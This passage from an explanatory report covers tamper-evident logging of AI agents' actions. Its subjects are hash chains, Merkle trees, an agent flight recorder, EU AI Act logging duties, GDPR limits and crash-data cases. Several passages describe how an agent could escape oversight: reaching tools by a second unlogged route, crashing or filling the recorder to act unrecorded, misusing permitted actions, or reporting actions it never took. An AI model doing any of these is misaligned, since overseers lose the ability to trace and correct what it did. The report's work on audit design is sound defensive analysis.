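|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens application 5512 | 512 | 512 |
| 2. Opens lending policy 2023 | 967 | 969 |
| 3. Finds 8 months in post | 787 | 861 |
| 4. Sends letter type 31 | 150 | 888 |

If the bank changes only the text, an auditor who recomputes entry 2 gets 969 but finds 967 in the log. If the bank also corrects that hash, entry 3 no longer matches. The bank then has to replace every later hash, and the chain ends in 888. An auditor who wrote down 150 on the day of the refusal would know that the log had changed.

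The toy function is too weak for real use. The bank could change the 8 in entry 3 to 934, which brings the hash back to 787 and hides the forgery from anyone who checks only the hashes. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find an entry that restores the original hash after a forgery.

The chain is weakest at its end. No later hash depends on entry 4, so the bank could delete it and leave a valid chain of three entries. An auditor would notice only if they already knew entry 4's hash or how many entries there should be.

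### Proving that one entry is in the log

Clara's lawyer may want proof that the log contains her refusal. With a plain hash chain, the bank would have to supply the hashes of all the later entries so that the lawyer could recompute the chain to its end. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that such a proof could take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events, compared with 3 kilobytes using their own method.

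It uses a Merkle tree. The software hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It does the same with the results until one hash, the root, is left. With four entries, the root is:

root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

The letters stand for the hashes of the entries. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the bank gives the lawyer the entry and the hashes a and H(c ‖ d). The lawyer computes b from the entry, uses the three hashes to compute the root, and compares the result with the root that the bank published earlier. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a log of a million entries needs 20 levels, and the proof consists of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The lawyer does not see any other applicant's entry.

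Crosby and Wallach also show how the operator can prove that today's log contains all of last month's log unchanged. To check this, an auditor needs only the two roots and a few hashes from inside the tree. Their prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine computed the signatures. They stress that somebody has to ask for these proofs, because tampering with a log that nobody checks will go unnoticed.

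### Keys that change after every entry

Someone who breaks into the recorder can recompute all its hashes and sign them with any key stored there. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and stops the intruder from reading entries written before the break-in, or from changing or destroying them undetected. Bellare and Yee (2001) also apply this kind of protection, called forward security, to logs that must survive a break-in.

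In a simple version, the recorder and an auditor start with the same secret key, k₁. The recorder uses k₁ to compute a tag for entry 1, then computes the next key, k₂ = H(k₁), where H is a one-way hash function, and erases k₁. It does the same with each new key and entry. An intruder who arrives after entry 3 finds only k₄ and cannot reverse H to recover k₂, so they cannot make a valid tag for an altered entry 2. The auditor still has k₁ and can compute every later key to check the tags.

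The intruder can still write whatever they like from entry 4 onwards. The method also does little against a dishonest operator. The bank set up the recorder, so it could have kept a copy of k₁ and used it to rewrite the whole log. Changing the keys protects the bank's log from an outsider, or from an agent that breaks into the recorder, but the regulator needs another safeguard against the bank.

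### Witnesses and secure hardware

A witness outside the bank can protect the regulator by regularly receiving the latest hash. If the witness already has the hash 150, the bank cannot later present a chain that ends in 888. The bank could still rewrite entries made since the last delivery, up to 100 of them if it sends a hash after every 100 entries.

Certificate Transparency applies this idea on a large scale. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and a false certificate could let a criminal impersonate a bank. Public logs based on Merkle trees list the certificates, and outsiders check that the logs only ever grow. They also have to check that everybody sees the same log, because a dishonest operator could fork it, keeping two valid versions and showing one to Clara and the other to the regulator. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors compare the roots they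 have received, since two versions have different roots.

Certificate Transparency does not fully follow the rule of recording first. When someone submits a certificate, the log can return a signed promise to add it within a set time. For a refusal letter, such a promise would be weaker than Beshane's confirmation that the record is already in storage.

Secure hardware can address the same problem on the operator's premises. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs code which even the computer's owner should not be able to alter. The processor can sign a hash of that code, and a regulator can compare the hash with that of a published recorder. A match is evidence that the bank has not swapped in a recorder that skips entries. The regulator must still trust the chip's manufacturer, and the chip must withstand an attacker who owns it and can take it apart.

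### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine several of these methods in a recorder for agents. Each entry has eight parts:

- the action the model requested
- the policy checks on that action
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had used
- the software versions
- the person or agent that delegated the task.

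In Clara's case, the list of sources would include the hash of the 2023 policy. The entry would not contain the sentence in which the agent decided that her contract type made no difference, because the recorder leaves out the chain of thought. The designers excluded it because reasoning text varies between models and raises privacy and ownership concerns, and because suppliers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

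The recorder links entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree after every 100. It then computes a hash that depends on the tree's root and all the earlier roots. It publishes this hash, but none of the entries' content, on a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers maintain. The designers estimate that 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

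To test the recorder, they tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten different places:

| Tampering | Detected by hash chain alone | With Merkle trees | With blockchain as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version (fork) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed a change in one place out of ten, the final entry, because no entry followed it. The Merkle tree detected that change because the software had already completed the tree. An entry written since the last completed tree would still be at risk. The perfect scores mainly confirm that the software does what the mathematics predicts, and they are little evidence of how it would withstand an attacker who steals the keys.

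Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in 100 took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it completed a tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not report waiting for storage to confirm each entry, so their 48 microseconds should not be compared with Beshane's 16 milliseconds. They also replayed real agent runs, but these contained only 38 events.

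The separate fields made the log easier to search. In one staged incident, the designers looked for the policy check that had assessed a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 results, only one of them correct, while a search of the relevant field returned just the correct one. The designers had planted the fault and written the searches themselves, so a real investigator should expect a smaller improvement.

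The bank probably does not need a blockchain. The designers say that a hash chain is enough for internal audits if it is kept on storage that cannot be overwritten, and they accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides trust it. A bank and its regulator could easily agree on one. A blockchain is more useful when agents from two companies have dealt with each other and neither company trusts the other's records.

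### Missing events and false entries

All these methods can show that nobody has changed an entry, but not that every event has an entry or that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. If a programmer gives the bank's agent a second route to the mail server, letters can go out without an entry while every hash in the log remains valid.

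A false entry passes the same checks as a true one. If the agent's software reports that it contacted Clara's employer when it did not, the recorder preserves the false report. Entries are more reliable when the recorder observes the event directly, for example because it forwarded the request. For anything else, the recorder depends on what other software reports. Beshane's prototype does not verify the model identity, user identity or time that callers supply. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that a human approval carry the approver's digital signature, so that software cannot simply write "approved" in the log.

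Sequence numbers can expose some missing events, depending on which component assigns them. If the recorder assigns the numbers, an event that never reaches it gets no number and leaves no gap. It would be better for the server that runs the model to number each reply before sending it on. If the log then contained replies 41, 42 and 44, an auditor could see that reply 43 was missing.

Operators can also compare the recorder's log with logs that the tools keep. Suppose the bank does this for one day:

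| Tool | Entries in the recorder | Requests in the tool's own log |
|---|---|---|
| Land registry | 3,412 | 3,412 |
| Credit agency | 1,020 | 1,019 |
| Mail server | 987 | 991 |

The extra credit check may be a request that the recorder saved just before a crash. The four extra letters are more worrying because the agent may have found another way to reach the mail server, though a clerk may also have sent them by hand. METR's investigators made a similar comparison when they traced messages on the agents' board back to transcripts. The comparison is most convincing when an outsider such as the land registry keeps the other log, because the bank could alter its own mail server's log to match. Comparing logs cannot reveal an event that is missing from both.

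More strictly, the tools could reject any request without a valid receipt from the recorder. The land registry could use the public key to check the signature on a receipt like Beshane's, though Beshane did not test this use. The registry would then refuse requests from an agent that bypassed the gateway. The bank could still cheat by signing receipts without saving the entries, unless secure hardware held the key and signed only after the entry was stored. Every tool's owner would also have to cooperate, and many have no reason to.

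The people affected could hold receipts too. If the bank sent Clara a receipt with her refusal letter, she could later demand the matching record. If the bank failed to produce it, she would have signed evidence that the record had existed.

### When the recorder fails

If an agent may act only after the recorder has saved an entry, it has to stop whenever the recorder does. A recorder that works 99.9 per cent of the time would halt the agent for about 8.8 hours a year. At 99.99 per cent, it would halt the agent for about 53 minutes a year.

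Systems differ in what they do when part of the recording process fails. Beshane's software stops if it cannot save a record, while AgentTrace lets the agent continue without one. Agent Flight Recorder lets actions continue when the blockchain is unavailable, which leaves the newest entries without an outside witness for longer.

The strongest reason to make an agent stop when its recorder fails is that otherwise the agent, or an intruder, could escape recording just by crashing the recorder or filling its disk. But stopping also lets an attacker use the same crash to shut down whatever depends on the agent, such as a bank's lending.

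For mortgages, stopping is clearly the better choice. Applications can wait in a queue, and a delay of a few hours hardly affects a decision that takes weeks. Bank staff could handle urgent cases by hand. The same goes for most decisions about hiring, benefits or insurance, where a wrong decision that nobody can trace does more damage than a late one.

Stopping when the recorder fails can be dangerous if the AI system controls something physical. A car cannot safely switch off its software at 44 miles per hour, and a care robot that finds someone on the floor should call for help whether or not its recorder works. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) examines agents in power grids, vehicles and similar settings. It draws on a safety standard under which designers define the conditions a system is built for, and the system switches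 to a safe fallback when they no longer hold.

A working recorder could be one of those conditions. If it failed, the car would pull over, the robot would raise alarms but accept no new tasks, and the grid's operators would go back to their conventional controls. Designers would have to list in advance which actions the system may take without a record. That list should be short and contain only actions that make the situation safer, since an agent could misuse anything on it to act unobserved. A small local memory could store even these actions until the recorder is working again and can copy them.

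A second recorder would make stoppages much rarer. If each worked 99.9 per cent of the time and they failed independently, both would be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. But two copies of the same program on the same power supply are likely to fail together, so the bank would need different software and separate power for each recorder to get close to that figure.

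## Whether operators will keep records unless the law compels them

A bank that puts a recorder between its mortgage agent and the agent's tools has to pay for the software, the storage and any hours when the agent must stop. Much of the benefit goes to other people, such as applicants who can use the records to prove that a refusal was wrong. Supporters of compulsory recording argue that few operators will therefore pay for it voluntarily. Opponents reply that lawsuits, insurers and customers already give operators enough reason to keep good records.

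### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose that keeping full traces for a year would have these effects:

| Effect (invented figures) | Bank | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Software, storage and staff | −€200,000 | |
| Faults found sooner | +€150,000 | +€400,000 |
| Compensation that applicants win by using the traces | −€100,000 | +€100,000 |
| Total | −€150,000 | +€500,000 |

The bank and its applicants together would gain €350,000 from the traces, but a bank that considered only its own accounts would not keep them. Cheaper storage might not change that decision. If the traces cost €100,000 instead of €200,000, the bank would still lose €50,000, although it would gain €50,000 if nobody could use them in court.

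Lawsuits could realistically discourage operators from keeping records, because a person who sues usually has to prove what went wrong. Clara would struggle to show that the bank's agent relied on an outdated lending policy if the bank had deleted the transcript.

Ignorance can also protect an operator from prosecution. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that US laws against computer intrusion generally apply to people who act intentionally or knowingly. Prosecutors would find it hard to use these laws against a company that didn't know its agent was breaking into other people's systems. A company that logs its agents' actions and reads the logs gives up some of that protection.

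### Lawsuits, insurers and customers

Opponents of compulsion can point out that companies rarely escape responsibility by blaming their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer from its website's chatbot, despite the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A US federal court has let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which supplies AI hiring software, can be liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers that use it. A company that expects such claims has a reason to keep evidence that it took care.

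The company with the strongest reason to keep records may be unable to keep them. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the largest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" in its terms for its AI's mistakes. Such terms weaken the provider's reason to keep detailed records. The customer carries the risk but may receive only a summary of the model's reasoning, and never its activations.

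Insurers and regulators can also reward good records. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak, who investigates incidents for the security company LevelBlue, says that a company can defend itself better if it has documented its decisions, including its reasons for not installing a safeguard. But she has seen companies write down that they needed a safeguard and then fail to install it, which hurt them with regulators and affected their insurance cover. She advises companies to record why dealing with a risk has to wait and when somebody will review it, rather than to write less.

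This is sensible advice for managers, who can choose their words in a memo. An automatic log is riskier for a company because it also records mistakes nobody has noticed yet.

Courts discourage the destruction of evidence, but mostly after a dispute has begun. Under the US federal rules, a company must preserve relevant data once it should expect a lawsuit. If it loses electronic data after that, a judge can tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. A bank that routinely deletes every trace after 30 days runs little risk under this rule if nobody has complained by then. Most wrong refusals would draw no complaint in that time, because applicants seldom know that anything went wrong.

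The other main objection to compulsion is that fixed rules preserve poor formats. A legislature that had listed the fields for an AI log in 2020 would probably have included the input, the score and the threshold, but it is unlikely to have thought of an agent's plans or tool calls. Operators might then have spent their money complying with the list and had little left for records that explain agents' behavior.

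### What companies throw away

Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* reports a 2026 survey of 450 senior IT leaders at large companies. Half of the organisations dropped or never collected an average of 86 per cent of their logs. Large companies spent an average of nearly $2.5 million a year each on logging tools, and two thirds of the organisations thought managing logs now cost more than it was worth.

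The survey's sponsor, Dynatrace, sells software for monitoring computer systems and analysing their logs, so it has an interest in making companies worry about missing logs. The figure of 86 per cent also covers logs of every kind, few of which are traces of AI decisions. Most computer logs consist of routine messages, and a company could discard many of them without losing anything an investigator would need.

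The deletions happen because the teams that delete logs usually have spending targets, while the people who need the logs after an incident work elsewhere in the company. The conflict between the bank and its applicants in the invented figures can therefore also arise inside one organisation. Companies that run AI systems report a sharp rise in the volume of their logs, which makes the conflict worse.

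Wityak's experience is consistent with this. Many times, her team has asked a client for logs and been told three days later that the client could not find them or had never stored them. Some clients wrongly believed they were logging certain events. Records of connections from the company's network to services such as ChatGPT and Claude are often the first to disappear, because the equipment overwrites them. Her clients had just had an incident and called for help, so they may be worse prepared than most companies. But if she is right that many were mistaken about their own logs, better incentives alone would not have helped them, since they thought they were already keeping the records.

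OpenAI, however, had kept long transcripts of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although no general American law required it to. AI developers benefit directly from keeping transcripts because they use them to train and test their models. A bank that rents a finished model has much less use for transcripts.

### Crash data that Tesla said it could not find

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when the driver bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

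Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" containing video and other data, then removed its own copy. When lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family asked for the data, Tesla said it could not find it. The lawyers hired a specialist, who recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer and found evidence that the snapshot had reached Tesla. Tesla then found the snapshot on its own servers. It denied hiding the data on purpose.

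In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive. The company blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

Opponents of compulsory recording could fairly cite this case. The car recorded the crash although no law required the snapshot, the lawsuit uncovered the data, and the size of the award gives other manufacturers a reason to search their servers more carefully. But the jury had to decide on the design of Autopilot and on Tesla's warnings to drivers, so nobody can tell how much the missing data added to the award.

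The case also shows how much a claimant may need to obtain a record that already exists. These lawyers had the wrecked car's computer, a specialist who could read its memory, and enough money to continue for years. Clara would have no access to the bank's server. A duty to tell the family promptly what the car had recorded, and to give them a copy, would have helped them. A duty to record would not have helped much, because the car was already recording.

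### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying put, and dragged her about 20 feet.

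The car had recorded enough for Cruise to know about the dragging by the next morning. But the company's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that staff had played the video in meetings with officials and let it "speak for itself" instead of mentioning the dragging. Poor internet connections had interfered with some of the showings.

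California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Cruise depended on the trust of regulators and passengers, so it had strong commercial reasons to be open. It still left the worst part of the crash out of its report. This counts strongly against the view that reputation makes compulsion unnecessary, although one company's behaviour in a crisis may not be typical. A compulsory recorder would have made no difference, because no one disputed the recording. The authorities could punish Cruise because NHTSA already required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, and giving a federal agency a false report is a crime.

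### Recorders in ordinary cars

Crash recorders in cars offer the best comparison of voluntary and compulsory recording, because car makers have fitted them for decades under different rules in different places. A car's event data recorder stores a few seconds of data around a crash. Automated driving systems need another device to record whether the driver or the system was in control.

| | United States, event data recorder | European Union, event data recorder | UN Regulation 157, automated lane-keeping |
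|---|---|---|---|
| Must manufacturers fit it? | No, but any recorder they fit must meet federal rules | Yes, in new car models since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024 | Yes, in any car approved under the regulation |
| What it stores | At least 15 kinds of data, including speed, throttle, braking, seat belt use and airbag timing | Speed, braking, the car's position and tilt, and the state of its safety systems | Times when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or failed |
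| Main question it helps to answer | How the car moved in the crash | How the car moved in the crash | Whether the driver or the software was driving |

The American experience with car data recorders is the strongest evidence against compulsion. An estimated 40 million cars already had recorders in 2004. When NHTSA issued its rules in 2006, it expected more than 85 per cent of vehicles to have one by 2010 even if manufacturers were not required to fit them. It therefore regulated only what the recorders should store, and warned that it might reconsider if the trend did not continue.

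Manufacturers readily fitted these recorders because most are part of the airbag control module, which already measures the crash. Storing the measurements therefore costs little, and engineers can use them to improve the airbags. The record also contains mostly facts about the driver's behaviour, such as speed and braking, which often help the manufacturer in court. AI operators have less incentive to keep records, because a detailed trace costs more and mainly contains evidence about their own systems.

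Carmakers that fitted recorders voluntarily did not make the data widely available either. By October 2009 only General Motors, Ford and Daimler Chrysler had made their recorders' data publicly readable. Owners of other makes might have had a recorder but no way to read it. NHTSA's rules were meant to correct this, but the agency postponed the compliance date from 2010 to 2012.

These rules also provide some support for the objection about frozen formats. The 2006 version was designed around a human driver with a throttle, a brake and a seat belt. In 2020 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Tempe crash, pointed out that driver-assistance systems could collect useful crash data, but that federal regulators had not standardised it. Still, without the rules there might have been no common format.

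Lawmakers can write a separate rule for automated driving, as they did with Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's constant attention. The record it requires would show that the software was driving and had not prompted the driver to take over, but not that it had classified a pedestrian first as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, as happened in Tempe.

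### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union has made logging a legal requirement for many AI systems. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive purposes, such as assessing credit applications or filtering job applicants, or in the safety functions of certain products. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it.

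The logs must contain events that help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after its release, and help the deployer monitor how it operates.

Article 12 lists minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Its logs must contain:

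- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

Even this list does not require the minimum log to include a picture that produced no match. If the software fails to recognise a missing child, an investigator would need that picture, just as the expert using TEIRESIAS needed the rules that had failed.

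The bank has no such list. The appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Article 12 does not mention written reasoning, activations or the means to replay a decision. It requires records of events, so the bank might comply with a log showing that an application arrived, the model returned a score of 0.62 and a refusal went out. A regulator could object that this is too little, because the Act requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The bank and the regulator would then have to argue about what that phrase means for a mortgage.

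The Act also does not require the log to be tamper-evident. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that Article 12 does not contain the word "tamper-proof". Courts regularly accept ordinary business records, so the article goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if somebody could alter it without detection. Its author is also building a product that signs agents' logs. Still, a bank that can change its own log should expect the other side in court to question it.

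### Six months of logs

Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws can change this period. Financial firms keep the logs with the documents they already maintain under financial services law.

Six months may be too short a time to keep logs of mortgage decisions. If Clara learns of the bank's policy change from a friend nine months after her refusal, the bank may already have deleted the log. It would have to justify the six-month period, but the evidence would already be gone.

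The same problem affects regulators. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the Commission's AI Office new powers over the operators it supervises directly. The Office can inspect their premises, copy their records and order them to retain any data it needs to check their compliance. It can impose fines and other measures for up to five years after an infringement, but an order to retain data cannot recover a log that an operator has already deleted. The Office may therefore have four and a half years left to act without the relevant log.

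The maximum fine for breaking the logging rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. Giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1 per cent, so a company with an embarrassing log could be fined more for destroying it than for misdescribing it.

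None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for credit, hiring and similar uses on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that launched its mortgage system in November 2027 and left the design alone might never have to meet the logging requirement. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding old software, but it also gives them a reason to release systems before the deadline and avoid improving them afterwards.

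### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 12 into instructions that an engineer can follow. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 refers to it and adapts it to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had reached enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and its European version as still a final draft.

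CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for the European standard, about six months before the first logging duties apply. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible, decided that a draft that does well at enquiry can skip the formal vote, and that they would deal with the comments in the next version. The published standard might therefore contain faults that experts already pointed out.

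The standard would have legal effect only after the European Commission refers to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether a standard reflects the Act. Once the reference appears, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the matching legal requirements. Companies may still comply in another way, which weakens the concern that the standard will lock in one format. Most will probably choose the standard, though, because it is safer.

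The draft defines traceability more narrowly than an investigator would like. A system is traceable if its logs allow an authority or provider to verify that it was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The classifier that wrongly labelled Anna self-employed would pass this test, because it was the approved version and was assessing loan applications as intended.

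Other parts of the draft go further than the Act. CEN defines an event as any change of state, including an expected change that does not happen. The software's failure to test the exception in Boris's case would count as an event under that definition. But the draft's examples are mostly changes in sensor readings, accuracy, computer load and data quality, and the provider decides which events to log after studying the risks. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its operator would have to keep the logs until somebody could identify the harm and its cause, which could take much longer than six months.

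### The United States

American companies have no comparable general duty. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, reported in September 2026 that no broad US law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes concrete harm. Existing laws apply to particular consequences. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people of certain leaks of personal data. A company can comply with either law without keeping any record of an AI system's decisions.

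Some older laws do protect records of individual decisions. Under the federal rules on equal credit opportunity, a lender must generally keep a consumer's application, and any recorded information it used to evaluate the application, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision. If Clara lived in the United States, the lender would have to keep her documents for more than four times as long as the AI Act's minimum for logs. It is much less clear whether "recorded information" includes an agent's plans or chain of thought, because the rule was written when loan officers read the files.

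California's new law on advanced AI requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help somebody build a biological weapon. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law mainly covers information about models and serious incidents, and it does not require banks or other operators to log individual decisions.

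Congress is considering several bills. One would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour by their systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another would let the secretary of commerce demand evidence that companies were taking precautions against harm. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright, it could make developers and business users of AI agents civilly and criminally liable when those agents hack into other systems. Neither CNA nor Dickinson Wright describes any of these bills as requiring logs.

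New liability rules could still encourage companies to keep records, depending on what a claimant has to prove. If a company is liable whenever its agent breaks into a system, it gains nothing by not knowing what the agent did, and it may want a log to show that somebody else's agent was responsible. But if it is liable only when it knew about the danger, a detailed log could be used to prove that it knew. A duty to report dangerous behaviour has the same weakness, because a company cannot report behaviour it never recorded. Lawmakers who want to rely on liability or reporting would therefore do better to require the records as well.

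### Testing whether a company can reconstruct a case

A law can require useful records without fixing their format. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on technology governance, proposes that regulators ask a company to reconstruct one recent decision from its records within a set time. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work.

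The resulting file would show what the system received and produced, what people changed, and when. It would identify the model, instructions and settings in use, the main information behind the outcome and its source, and the person responsible for reviewing the case. If a company could not produce the file, the regulator would treat this as a weakness to correct and retest, rather than as proof of wrongdoing.

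Clara's bank would fail such a drill if it had logged only her application and the refusal. It could pass with a transcript, a replay or a format not yet invented, so the objection about frozen formats is much weaker. The drill would also catch companies like Wityak's clients, who believed they had logs and learned otherwise only when somebody asked for them.

Bouzoukas illustrates the idea with a hypothetical company and reports no trial of it. If the company could choose the case, it would choose one with a complete file, so the regulator should pick at random. Some of the cases should be a year old, because the regulator could not discover from a recent case that the company deletes its traces after 30 days. A bank could still pass with Anna's file, which would contain her payslips, the model's version and the label "self-employed, 0.62", even if nobody at the bank knew why the network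 had chosen that label.

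## The case for recording less

A bank can reconstruct any mortgage decision from the past year only if it keeps the payslips, contracts and letters of everyone who applied, including the great majority who never complain. People who would limit recording think the risks of keeping these files outweigh the benefits, because most will never help anyone find a fault, yet any of them can leak, turn up in a lawsuit or be used for a purpose the applicant didn't know about.

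### A record of everyone the system deals with

An agent's transcript contains whatever the agent read. In Mondaq's (2026) examples, a coding agent reads source code and passwords, a personnel agent reads CVs, and a healthcare agent reads patients' charts. Chatbot logs can be just as sensitive. OpenAI warned, according to The Decoder, that ChatGPT conversations often exceed 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords.

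Thieves want such files, and operators sometimes leave them unprotected. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. Making the log tamper-evident would not have protected it from theft, because a hash chain reveals changes to a log but not copying.

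A full trace also contains the operator's secrets, such as its system prompt and the thresholds it uses to detect fraud. An applicant who knew those thresholds could write an application that stays just under them. This is a legitimate reason to keep a trace confidential, though a bank could also use it as an excuse to hide a mistake.

A supplier that keeps transcripts for finding faults may also be tempted to train its next model on them. Mondaq warns that suppliers do train models on their customers' prompts and records, which the customers' contracts may not allow.

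### Evidence and erasure in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, limits what the bank may keep. An organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). People can also demand deletion in certain circumstances, for instance when the organisation no longer needs the data (the right to erasure).

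But the GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they followed its rules. According to Mondaq, people facing important decisions made entirely by software have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them and to a human review. The bank could hardly give Clara a proper review of its decision to refuse her if it had deleted the transcript.

The two sets of duties conflict less than they appear to. The right to erasure has exceptions for data that EU or national law requires an organisation to keep, and for data it needs for legal claims. If Clara asked for deletion the day after the bank refused her application, the bank could probably keep the evidence for as long as she could sue. It would have much more trouble justifying keeping every applicant's full transcript indefinitely in case somebody wanted it.

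That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to store activations until better tools can read them. Activations computed from Clara's payslips are probably personal data as long as the bank can link them to her, and "someone may learn to interpret this later" is a weak reason to keep them under the storage limitation principle. Supporters could answer that the bank may keep them for as long as she can challenge the decision, but that gives researchers a few years at most.

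### Why a hash may still be personal data

An operator might hope to satisfy both duties by deleting the personal data and keeping only its hash, from which nobody can compute the original.

But people can guess the original. Suppose a log contains the hash of Clara's ten-digit phone number. There are 10 billion such numbers, so a computer that hashes 100 million a second can try them all in 100 seconds and find the match. Dates of birth are even easier to guess, since a century has only about 36,500 days.

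Nobody could guess an entire 40-page loan file in this way. But if the bank still has the file, it can hash the file again and find Clara's entry. The GDPR counts data as personal if someone can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. In 2014 the EU's data-protection authorities advised that hashing generally pseudonymises data, meaning it replaces the obvious identifiers but leaves a way to identify the person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data might not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The same hash can therefore be personal data for the bank but not for the timestamping service that receives it.

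Engineers can make guessing impractical by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it. If the bank later deletes both Clara's entry and its salt, the remaining hash keeps the chain intact, and an outsider can learn practically nothing from it. Publishing one hash for every 100 entries, as Agent Flight Recorder does, also exposes much less than publishing a hash for each person. This matters most on a blockchain, where nobody can delete a hash that turns out to identify someone.

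### The order to keep deleted conversations

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The best evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their work was in users' conversations, so in January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI preserve those conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. OpenAI replied that users had chosen to delete them and that privacy laws around the world provided for this.

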